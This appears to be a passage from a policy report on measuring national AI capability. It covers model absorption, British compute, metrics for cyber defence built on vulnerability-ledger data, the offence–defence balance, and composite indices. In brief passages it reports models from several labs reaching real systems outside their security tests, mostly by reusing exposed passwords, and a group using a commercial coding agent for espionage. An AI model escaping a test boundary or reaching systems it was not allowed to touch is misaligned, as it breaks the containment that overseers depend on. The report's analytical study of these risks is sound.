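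Slow absorption delays a lead but does not by itself remove it. Suppose, with invented figures, that country A gets a model eight months before country B, and that both armies need 36 months to put it into service. A's army will have it after 36 months and B's after 44, so A is still eight months ahead. If B's army needs only 24 months, B will have the model in service after 32 months, four months before A. B overtakes A only if its absorption time is shorter than A's by more than A's original lead. Such a difference is quite possible when absorption takes years, but anyone relying on it would have to show that it exists.

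A country may also lead in models that its armed forces cannot freely use, and neither benchmarks nor chip counts would show this. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks. After it refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The main reply to the absorption argument is that software agents may shorten the delay. An agent can clean data and write the code that links a model to an old system, both of which are on Estes's list. Cyber units may hardly have to wait. The group that used Claude Code for espionage did not need new vehicles or a retrained brigade. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it combined a commercial agent with unsophisticated and largely open-source tools.

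The reply is much weaker for ground forces. An agent cannot decide who has authority to fire or who is accountable for an error, and soldiers still need time to practise with new equipment. Planners should therefore assume that a rival will use a new model in cyber operations within weeks or months, but for conventional defence they should estimate each side's absorption time rather than assume it matches the lag between models.

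### Ahead on one measure, behind on another

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre divide the competition between the United States and China into five races. They judge the American position to be much weaker in the other four than in the race to build the best model.

| Race | Kahl and Mitre's assessment |
|---|---|
| To innovate | The United States has a narrow and fragile lead |
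| To bring AI into national security organisations | China has a structural advantage, because the state directs civilian technology to the military |
| To bring AI into the economy | The United States excels in software; China leads in manufacturing and industrial robots |
| To supply the world's AI infrastructure | The United States concentrates on wealthy partners; China offers cheaper systems to developing countries |
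| To the bottom | Both are tempted to cut corners on safety, and neither should want to win |

Only the races to integrate AI into security organisations and the economy concern how much a country uses it. Kahl and Mitre base their verdict on security organisations on how each state is organised, but a structural advantage is only a reason to expect faster adoption and doesn't measure it. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) also finds that the United States is betting on frontier AI and China on deployment at scale, and describes its scorecard as a qualitative judgement. Brookings similarly reports that Chinese policymakers put more weight on efficient models and their adoption than on a single race to the most general AI.

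A drafter should not treat these as five areas where the country must lead. China's lead in factory robots may take business from American companies, but it does not by itself cause the United States to fail any of the five protective tests. The lead would matter for conventional defence if the robots let China replace drones faster than American forces could destroy them, and the conventional defence exercise could include that rate of production.

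### Britain's capacity to run models

Britain is building public computing capacity that could run capable models, but it is far less than the leaders use to train theirs. The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that in July 2024 the national AI computing service offered early users about 400 chips. A year later it had 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn, in Cambridge. DSIT planned a sixfold increase in Cambridge by spring 2026, but on 27 April Narayan reported the same numbers as in July 2025.

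DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) gives the combined capacity of the two machines as 21 exaFLOPS, or 21 quintillion calculations a second, and sets a target of 420 by 2030. Even if all the chips in both machines were H100s, they would total only about 13 exaFLOPS by the eight-bit rating that Epoch AI uses. The government has probably used a rating that gives higher figures, so a drafter would need to convert its figure before comparing it with other countries' totals.

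Isambard-AI has a 5-megawatt grid connection (Jones, 2025, *Britain’s Isambard-AI supercomputer comes online with new grid connection*). It cost £225 million. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, or 26 to 36 times the capacity of Isambard-AI's connection.

Isambard-AI is more substantial for running models. Each of its chips contains an H100 processor with 96 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 500 gigabytes, so at least six chips must share them. H100s cannot use the faster four-bit arithmetic of Blackwell chips, and they perform about a sixth as many operations a second as the average chip in the earlier table. If throughput falls in proportion, the whole machine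 could run about 150,000 copies on general requests, 46,000 as coding agents, or 3,800 in long sessions.

The scaling is crude because running a model also depends on memory. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that a close relative of the H100 nearly matches Blackwell chips on many inference jobs, but that Blackwell chips are up to five times better on others. The comparison appears to adjust for cost, so older chips may be reasonable value for a country that mainly wants to run models.

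Whether 3,800 copies are enough depends on what the protective functions require. Suppose 400 British hospitals, utilities and agencies each needed ten copies to read long stretches of code and network records after a cut-off. They would need 4,000 copies, slightly more than the whole machine could run. If each copy worked with 25,000 tokens at a time, all 4,000 would use less than a tenth of the machine.

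This capacity contributes most directly to the cut-off function, provided Britain already holds the weights of a suitable model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep lawfully obtained weights and the means to run them, and estimate that such capacity costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. However, having the machine is not enough to pass the test. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, in fields from dementia to dairy farming. The roadmap guarantees access for the AI Security Institute and the government's Sovereign AI Unit. Hospitals and utilities would need a similar guarantee, and a switch-off drill would have to show that their work could move to Bristol in time.

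Commercial data centres in Britain could supply more computing power, but a drafter cannot measure it by counting them. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the presence of a cloud provider's local data centres does not show how many AI chips they contain. A cut-off might also extend to American cloud services, and University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* acknowledges that the public sector still relies heavily on American technology. The same article describes a domestic alternative for coding, a model that the company Cosine is training with government support and aims to deliver in late 2026. BT, BAE Systems and several banks are helping to shape it.

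An older or weaker model would still help with the cyber function. Woodward and Rogoyski say that sorting through network logs, writing rules to detect intruders, deciding which flaws to patch first and reviewing code do not need a frontier model. They call such a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". A sufficiency standard does not require parity, but the simulated attacks would have to show that this floor is high enough.

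The capacity contributes less to the other functions. Extra copies could help scientists analyse a pathogen, but laboratories and hospitals would still have to contain the outbreak. They could help analysts sort sonar data, but they would not make Britain's submarines quieter. In conventional defence, a unit that loses its communications loses access to Isambard-AI, so Britain would need a separate count of the chips its forces carry.

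## Measuring how well a country is defended against AI-assisted attack

*Defensive coverage* is the share of what needs protecting that is protected, together with how quickly defenders close the gaps. It measures security more directly than chips, models or running copies, which measure what a country could do. A country can raise its coverage without threatening anyone, although an AI that finds flaws for a defender can often find them for an attacker too.

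### Three numbers for cyber defence

A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. The software's makers correct it by releasing a *patch*, but the flaw stays open on every computer where nobody has installed the patch. *Exploitation* is an attacker's use of the flaw. Three numbers describe how well a country is covered:

share examined = essential systems searched for flaws ÷ all essential systems

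share fixed = flaws fixed ÷ flaws found

exposure per flaw = days until the fix − days until exploitation

Both counts of days start when someone discovers the flaw, and exposure is zero if the fix comes first.

Suppose a country has 1,000 essential systems with ten serious flaws in each (the figures are invented). Its defenders examine 800 systems, find every flaw in them and fix 60 percent. They have fixed 4,800 of the 10,000 flaws, so coverage is 48 percent (0.8 × 0.6). If they examined the other 200 systems and still fixed 60 percent of what they found, coverage would rise to 60 percent. If they instead fixed 90 percent of the flaws in the first 800 systems, it would rise to 72 percent. This country should hire people to install patches before it pays for more searching.

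Flaws that defenders eventually fix are also dangerous until they fix them. If ten new serious flaws are discovered each week, the average number open to attack on any day is ten multiplied by the average exposure per flaw in weeks.

| Days until the fix | Days until exploitation | Exposure per flaw (days) | Flaws open to attack on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 30 | 57 | 81 |
| 87 | 3 | 84 | 120 |
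| 14 | 3 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Between the top two rows, the attackers got faster and the country's exposure rose by half, though its defenders worked as before. A rival's progress therefore does raise the standard here, in that the country must fix flaws faster, but this may or may not require a better model.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

There is little public evidence on what share of systems has been examined. Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that independent assessors had examined 58 critical government computer systems in 2024 and found significant gaps. Departments also ran at least 228 outdated systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable they were.

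The evidence on the share of flaws that get fixed is much better, because Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The ledger is part of Project Glasswing, which has given software companies and security researchers access to Mythos Preview and later models since April 2026. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a critical review by VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. On 2 November, the ledger listed 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the *maintainers*, the people who look after each program, so about 4 percent were marked as fixed.

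Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the same date gives a higher figure of 12 percent. Maintainers had released patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that only 217 of those 629 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The 12 percent is the better measure of coverage, since a patch works whether or not anyone has updated the ledger. But Anthropic warns that users may not have installed the patches widely. Open-source programs run in every country and the same patches are available to all, so national coverage depends on who installs them.

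On 22 May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 patched flaws out of 1,596 reported, or 6 percent. The share patched has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. A standard that set a target only for the share patched would count this as progress, so a standard should also state how many known flaws remain open.

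Some of these reports do not describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check, often because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, assessed 25 of 34 such reports and rejected 19 of them. If 19 in every 34 unchecked reports were wrong, maintainers would still have patched only about 19 percent of the real flaws.

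Human capacity limits how quickly flaws found by AI can be fixed. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. In an earlier update, Anthropic said the limit was people's capacity to sort and report the findings and to design and install patches. Maintainers may respond better to fewer, better-checked reports. KIberblick, which runs its own AI-assisted search and checks each finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. That is a small sample, and KIberblick has an interest in the comparison.

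An organisation can fix security issues faster in systems it controls. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal issues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), but outsiders can't calculate what share it fixed without knowing how many it found. Microsoft, Cisco and other partners also patch their own products without adding entries to the ledger, so 12 percent is not an estimate for software in general.

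AI can write patches quickly when nobody has to approve them. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' automated systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or 80 percent, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. The organisers' software could immediately test whether a patch worked, and a bad patch lost a team points but could not disrupt a working service such as a hospital. The gap between that 80 percent and the 12 percent on Anthropic's dashboard roughly indicates how much of the work comes after someone has written a patch.

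### How long defenders have

Public figures on how quickly flaws are patched and exploited seem to contradict each other. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, in data from February 2026, the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use and 107 days for others. The security firm Rapid7 found that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026 (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). But *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) gives a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its confirmed exploitation. A defender who patches in 87 days would finish 84 days after exploitation by Rapid7's figure, but about six months before it by Heaton's.

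The two figures cover different flaws. Rapid7 looked at one recent quarter, while Heaton used 1,656 entries in the American government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. That catalogue began only in November 2021, so attackers may have used older flaws long before they were listed. Heaton's distribution is more useful than the median, which hides the gap between flaws exploited quickly and those exploited slowly. Some 30 percent of the flaws were in use within 30 days of publication, including 13 percent on the day itself or earlier, while 47 percent took more than a year. An organisation that patches in 87 days is too late for the 30 percent but in good time for the 47 percent.

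Flaws also differ in how much they matter. Tsarfaty and Begam of Microsoft find in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (2026) that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of high-impact flaws. An organisation could fix 95 percent of its flaws and leave open the few that attackers use, so a standard should include a separate figure for the share of that subset that is fixed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic and finds that attackers have used only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could also mean that private reporting kept attackers from using the other flaws. Most of the 4,460 reported flaws that have no patch cannot be among the 442, so the low number used is weak evidence of what would happen if an attacker found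 the unpatched flaws independently.

### What British officials reported in 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began the year fairly hopeful about defenders. In March it reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, for about £65 an attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the NCSC also found the models' activity noisy and fairly easy to detect. In June its operations director, Paul Chichester, called the new models an opportunity. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats* (Witts, 2026) reports that government teams were using them to find flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces a post that AISI and the NCSC worked on together about how organisations could keep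 a "defender advantage".

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out the argument Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, made in September for why defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers. An attack either works or fails, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from, while a defensive measure often gives no such signal. Defenders also act on live systems, where mistakes matter more. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a patch that takes down a company's network does the same damage as a successful attack, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. This argument is consistent with the gap between DARPA's contest and Anthropic's ledger.

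Officials' warnings then grew stronger. On 3 November, Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever", but he also expected an unprecedented rise in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None used new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 1 December, after two models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*).

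These are informed judgements, but the agency published them without a count of attacks. Rapid7 found AI in just 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. That quarter ended in September, when the rise the NCSC described was only beginning.

### What decides whether AI helps attackers or defenders

Scholars call the relative ease of attack and defence the *offence–defence balance*. Rebecca Slayton argued in "What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?" (2017) that it depends on what each side stands to gain and what it must spend, largely on skilled people and the organisations that manage them, and is not a fixed property of a technology. Slayton estimated that Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, very likely cost its makers much more than it cost Iran. On this view, attackers often succeed because defenders manage complex systems badly, and a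 better AI model helps a badly run utility only if somebody there can act on what it finds.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when both sides invest more, in "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019). For software flaws, they expect growing investment to help attackers at first and defenders later. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use the flaws that it has found and the defender has not:

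usable flaws = 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

When the attacker and defender each find 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker has 9 it can use. At 50 percent it has 25, and at 90 percent it has 9 again, because the defender has also found almost all of them.

This assumes the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only a share *r* of them, the formula becomes 100 × *p* × (1 − *r* × *p*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | If it fixes half | If it fixes 12 percent |
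|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 80 |

In this model, AI improvements that both sides share eventually favour the defender only if it fixes more than half of the flaws it finds. Below that, every shared improvement helps the attacker. If the defender fixes only 12 percent of what it finds, even a perfect model would barely help it. If there are 100 flaws and the attacker finds 90 percent of them, a defender that finds all 100 but fixes 12 would leave the attacker about 79 to use. A defender with a worse model, which finds only 70 but fixes nine tenths of those, would leave about 33.

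Dodge and Hochberg claim that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. The best available answer is that, for software flaws, a better fixing process can help more than a better model. But if attackers need only hours, people may be too slow to install patches, and defenders will need AI that they trust to act alone. Chismon regards that as an unsolved problem.

The model also assumes a fixed number of software flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little coding expertise are using AI to write software that companies adopt, which adds new flaws as defenders remove old ones. If new flaws appear fast enough, defenders may never gain the advantage.

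Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone consider the organisations least able to keep up in "Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders" (2025). Many firms run old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. They have often escaped attack because they were not worth a skilled attacker's time. AI lowers the cost of an attack, so more of them become worth attacking. It also lets attackers exploit flaws sooner, so a firm that reaches the standard of today's best defenders may still be too slow.

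### The weakest target

Murphy and Stone's argument shows why a national average can mislead. Suppose two countries each have ten water companies, every company started with ten serious flaws, and each country has fixed 90 percent of its flaws. In the first country, every company has one flaw left. In the second, nine companies have none and the tenth still has all ten. An attacker can cut off water somewhere in either country, but can cut it off everywhere only in the first.

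Having many targets also favours the attacker. If each of 400 hospitals has a 99 percent chance of withstanding an attack, and the chances are independent, the probability that all 400 hold is less than 2 percent. A standard that required no hospital ever to fail would therefore be unachievable. The cyber function avoids this problem by allowing short outages.

A national report should give the number of essential services with at least one unfixed flaw that could stop them, and tell the officials responsible which services performed worst. It should also identify software that many services share, because one flaw in it can make them fail at the same time.

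### Biological defence

Defenders against a pathogen can measure the same things: how soon they detect it, how soon they have a medicine or vaccine, and how many people they can protect until then.

Early detection matters a great deal because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, a country that notices an outbreak 12 days sooner starts with an eighth as many cases. Under a public target called 7-1-7, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the authorities within one day and complete the first response within seven more. A study of 41 health events in five countries, published in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2023, found that about a quarter met all three parts.

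Protective equipment has to last until a countermeasure arrives:

unprotected days = days until a countermeasure is available − days that the equipment lasts

The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut this to 100 days. If a country had enough respirators to protect its essential workers for 60 days, they would then be unprotected for 266 days at the Covid pace, or 40 at the target pace. The country could close the remaining gap with more respirators or faster vaccines, and neither requires a better AI than the attacker's.

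The figures on protective equipment are poor. Governments seldom publish how large their current stocks are, how many essential workers have a respirator that fits, or how fast factories could make more respirators. American health officials did say in March 2020 that the national stockpile held about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks a severe pandemic would require. No published figures show how any of these defences would perform against an AI-assisted attack. But respirators work against any airborne pathogen, whoever designed it, so a drafter can set a target for them now.

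### What coverage misses

The share of flaws fixed counts only flaws that someone has found. Two teams searching independently can estimate how many remain unfound. If one team finds 80 flaws, another finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100. Together the teams have found 90 different flaws, so about ten are still unknown. The estimate will be too low if both teams use the same model, because they will tend to find and miss the same flaws. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger cannot be used for this estimate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines them as repeats of the company's own findings, although VulnCheck reads them as flaws that other people found first.

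Many intrusions do not need a software flaw. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The London think tank RUSI expects that if both sides have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will move to areas such as insider threats and attacks on physical equipment. The examiners should search for these weaknesses too, and simulated attacks should allow attackers to exploit them.

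Some threats have no defence to count. No country can stop a large nuclear attack, so a country's coverage against one is close to zero however safe it is. The nuclear function has to depend instead on the survival of the country's own weapons.

Coverage can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose a country has examined 800 of its 1,000 essential systems, 500 of them with a model from early 2025, and attackers now have models that find many flaws the older one missed. The real share examined is then closer to 30 percent than 80. Each entry in a national return should record the date of the search and the model used, and a system should count as unexamined once attackers have a much better model.

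## Combining the measures without a common unit

After measuring compute, models, deployment and defence, a drafter has figures in chips, months, copies and percentages. No formula converts a month of lag into a number of unpatched flaws. But a minister will want a single answer on whether the country has enough AI capability, and will probably ask how it compares with a rival.

The table gives invented scores out of 100 for two states. For compute and models, 100 is the leader's level, so State B has 12 percent of State A's computing power.

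| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 100 | 12 |
| Models | 100 | 94 |
| Deployment | 60 | 70 |
| Defence | 40 | 65 |

A has far more chips and a slightly better model. B's institutions use AI more widely, and its essential services are better protected.

### Weights that change the winner

A *weighted index* multiplies each score by a weight that represents its importance, then adds the results. If all four weights are 0.25, A leads by 75 to 60.25. An analyst who cares most about protection might choose 0.1 for compute, 0.1 for models, 0.3 for deployment and 0.5 for defence. With the same scores, B then leads by 64.1 to 58.

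Each set of weights implies a rate at which a gain in one measure makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, 20 extra points of compute make up for a loss of 20 points of defence. With the other set, it would take 100 points of compute. Nobody has evidence for either rate, and in many cases no rate would make sense, since extra chips at an advertising company do not protect a hospital.

Most of A's lead comes from compute, where the two states are 88 points apart. If the other three measures share the remaining weight equally, A wins whenever compute is weighted above about 0.1. An official who wanted a particular winner would only need to persuade others to accept a suitable weight for compute.

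The choice of scale can matter as much as the weights. Analysts often put compute on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts the same, because models tend to improve with each multiplication of compute rather than each addition. Suppose a thousandth of A's compute scores 0 and all of A's compute scores 100. B's compute score then rises from 12 to 69, and with equal weights B's index is 74.5, half a point behind A's.

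### How published indices choose their weights

The best-documented index of national AI activity is Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for Human-Centered AI. It combines 42 indicators, from journal papers to internet speed, for 36 countries. Four senior members of the team each weighted every indicator, and each of the eight groups of indicators, from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median weights. The United States scored 70.06 for 2023, China 40.17 and Britain 27.21. Smaller countries such as Singapore do much better when the figures are per person.

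The team thought education and responsible AI were fairly important but gave them lower weights because the data covered too few countries. Lowering weights for missing data is reasonable in an index of general activity but would be a bad rule for a security standard. Governments publish much less about their defences than companies publish about their models, so defence would get a low weight.

Fattorini and colleagues replace each missing figure with the median for all countries. A country whose figure is below the median would therefore score better by withholding it.

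The tool also rescales every indicator so that the highest country gets 100 and the lowest gets 0. A country's score can therefore fall because another country improved. If State A doubled its chips, B's compute score would drop from 12 to 6, even though B had as many chips as before. The news site Aigazine reports that China had 36.95 points in the 2025 edition. China's score may have fallen because the United States pulled further ahead, but the new edition also used different data and more metrics. Under a standard of "at least 40 points", China would have gone from passing to failing, and nobody could have learned why from the score alone.

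Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* page invites users to replace the default weights with their own, so the ranking depends on what the user considers important. Other compilers start from a different question. In *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), the telecoms news outlet Fierce Network asked who was building the strongest AI economy, rather than who had the most AI capability. China came first with 96.0, followed by South Korea, Sweden, Singapore and Finland. The United States, which led Stanford's 2023 ranking by 30 points, was not in the top five.

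The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists government-backed projects to build computing infrastructure, models or datasets outside the United States and China. By August it had 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Despite its name, the index has no weights and no overall score. Anyone ranking the countries would have to choose whether to count projects or money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the disclosed money.

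A list like this can be more useful to a drafter than a ranking. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that more than three fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. So about half of all the projects have a declared American partner, which matters a great deal for the cut-off test. In a composite score, the same projects might just have earned their countries points for investment.

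In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and research for Congress, recommends that analysts who do build an index recalculate it with other weights, scales and methods of combination to see which choices change the result. In the invented table, this would show that the order of A and B depends on the weight and scale for compute. The GAO also recommends checking whether rankings agree with what experts already believe. This can catch mistakes, but it can also make the exercise circular, because analysts who expect A to rank above B may keep adjusting the weights until it does.

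### A minimum on every measure

A drafter can avoid weights by setting a minimum for each measure and requiring a country to reach all of them. If every minimum is 50, country B fails on compute, and country A fails on defence even if it buys ten times as many chips.

This rule suits inputs that cannot replace one another. In Clancy and Naugle's model of national AI power, a country with plenty of AI chips can keep growing only until it runs short of the electricity or water needed to use them. An average of its chip, electricity and water supplies would not reveal that shortage. As measures of national power, Clancy and Naugle track total computing power and the number of frontier models in the latest generation, the last three generations and all generations, but they do not combine these measures.

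Economists who study poverty have developed the idea further. A household may have a decent income but no clean water and no school nearby, and an average could hide this. In "Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement" (2011), Sabina Alkire and James Foster set a cutoff for each kind of deprivation. They then count how many cutoffs a household misses, giving some more weight than others if necessary. A household is poor if its count reaches a second cutoff. The United Nations' global index uses a version of this method, with the second cutoff at a third of the weighted indicators.

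The Alkire–Foster measure for a whole population is:

adjusted poverty = share of households that are poor × average share of deprivations among the poor

A government could apply the same formula to its essential services. Suppose it checks 1,000 of them on four points, including whether they have tested backups and whether they can run without foreign AI. If 200 services fail on at least one point, and those 200 fail on half the points on average, the result is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the same 200 later fail on three quarters of the points on average, the result rises to 0.15, whereas a count of failing services would stay at 200. Officials can also break the result down by region or type of failure to see where to send help.

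The method needs no weights if missing any one minimum means that a country's capability is insufficient. If a country can miss one and still have "enough", somebody must decide whether missing the minimum for defence is as bad as missing the one for compute, which reopens the dispute over weights. The protective functions should use the stricter rule, since each is by definition something the capability must do.

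Under the strict version, the drafter has to defend every minimum separately, because a single unjustified minimum can make a country fail, while an unjustified weight may change an index by a few points. For example, the invented minimum of 50 for compute is on a scale relative to the leader, so it requires B to have at least half as many chips as A, whatever B needs them for. This is a weaker form of parity, and the requirement rises whenever A buys more chips. On the logarithmic scale, B scores 69 for compute and passes every minimum. A usable minimum therefore has to be in real units, such as enough chips to run 4,000 copies of a given model on long documents, with a reason for that number.

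Minimums also do not account for substitutes that do work. A water company that can run its pumps by hand may need much less AI than one that cannot, but it would fail the same minimum for deployment.

### NATO's armored division equivalents

An index and a set of minimums both measure what a country has. During the Cold War, American analysts tried to use what armies had to estimate how they would fare in a war, and their experience is the closest precedent for combining measures of AI.

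NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had different tanks, guns and helicopters, organised into divisions of different sizes. In the 1970s the US Army developed a scoring system to compare their ground forces, which *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (Lussier, 1988) explains for the Congressional Budget Office. Analysts first rated each weapon against a standard weapon of its type. For tanks, the standard was the M60A1, which counted as 1, while the M60A3 counted as 1.11 and the newer M1 as 1.31. They then multiplied that rating by a weight for the type of weapon, which the Army got by pooling the opinions of military experts. A tank's weight was 94 and a rifle's about 4.

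For a division with 150 tanks of each of the two newer models, the tanks were worth:

(150 × 1.11 + 150 × 1.31) × 94 = 34,122 points

With its other weapons included, Lussier's example division had 122,305 points. A standard American armored division had 130,458, so the example was worth 0.94 of an *armored division equivalent*. On the central front, the Warsaw Pact could send 121 divisions against NATO's 72, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. In armored division equivalents, the forces were 75 against 49, or about 1.5 to 1.

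The conversion corrected for the size of divisions and the quality of weapons, but it left out training, leadership, aircraft and supply. It also gave the thousandth tank the same score as the first. Lussier warned that anyone who designed a division by these scores would fill it with whichever weapon earned the most points per dollar. A ministry that had to raise an AI index would have the same incentive, and might buy chips because they are easier to get than people who can install patches.

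The political scientist Barry Posen focused on support forces, which the scores gave no value. An American armored division had about 16,500 soldiers and a Soviet tank division 10,500, and many of the extra Americans repaired vehicles or brought up fuel and ammunition. One Pentagon study estimated that Warsaw Pact units might last only five or six days in intense combat, while American units could keep fighting as long as their supplies lasted.

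Posen (1984), in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance*, called for carefully assessing the balance before NATO chose what to buy. Citing that article and the Pentagon study, Lussier calculated that the ratio would fall to about 1 to 1 if support made NATO's forces 50 percent more effective. Posen (1988), in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?*, likewise concluded that the two sides' ground forces were roughly equal if command and logistics were given due credit and the assumptions about mobilisation were reasonable.

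Nobody had measured that 50 percent, so it was partly an assumption that made NATO look less weak. But leaving support out meant assuming that it was worth nothing, which was less plausible. It is the same mistake to leave the people who check a model's work and install its patches out of an AI index.

Assumptions about timing mattered even more than support. Lussier found that the ratio never rose above 1.3 if NATO mobilised at once, France joined in and Polish and Czechoslovak forces stayed out. If NATO waited a week, France stayed out and the Soviet Union's allies fought, the ratio exceeded 3.7 two days after the Warsaw Pact mobilised. Lussier used the same weapon scores in both cases, so more precise data on tanks could not have narrowed the range.

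According to the Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017), officials gradually abandoned the scoring system because it was so subjective. Analysts also knew that equal scores did not guarantee a stable balance. While negotiators were discussing equal force levels in Europe, RAND's *Simulated Central Region Conflicts at Nominal Parity and Low Force Levels* (1989) simulated wars between sides with the same number of equivalent divisions.

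### Judging by outcome

*Net assessment* is the study of how two sides would fare against each other, given their geography, training, supplies and plans as well as their equipment. The Pentagon created an office for it in 1973 under Andrew Marshall, an analyst who had argued at RAND in the 1960s that lists of opposing forces do not show what those forces could do in a particular war. Analysts draw on history, intelligence, live exercises and war games, in which people play the commanders and a referee or a set of rules decides who wins each battle.

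For the two invented states, examiners might run each of three exercises ten times and require at least eight successes. The numbers of successes are invented too.

| Exercise | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services keep running under the other state's cyberattack | 4 | 9 |
| Forces hold the country's territory for the set time | 10 | 8 |
| The country copes with all foreign AI switched off | 9 | 8 |

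B passes every test, although it fell below the minimum for compute. Its defenders evidently had enough chips for their work, so the minimum was too high. The attackers used A's greater computing power against B in the cyber exercise, so the result reflects A's strength without anyone having to decide how many points of compute equal a point of defence.

The result of ten runs depends heavily on chance. A country with a true success rate of 70 percent would get at least eight successes 38 percent of the time. More runs reduce this problem, but a government can't shut down its hospitals' AI every week. Computer simulations are easy to repeat, but if a simulation has one wrong assumption, 10,000 runs will produce consistent but wrong results.

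Tests of outcomes are most repeatable when nobody has to judge who won. In the test of Kimi K3 on a simulated network, evaluators only had to check which step each model had reached, so another team could repeat the test with a new model.

War games about battles are much harder to repeat. The Dupuy Institute found that the Army's 2014 staff manual gave no method for calculating combat power. Planners estimated the ratio of forces, consulted a table apparently based on the old rule that attackers need three times the defenders' strength, and allowed for morale and leadership as they saw fit. If a referee decides battles by such ratios, the result again depends on the weighted index that the game was meant to replace.

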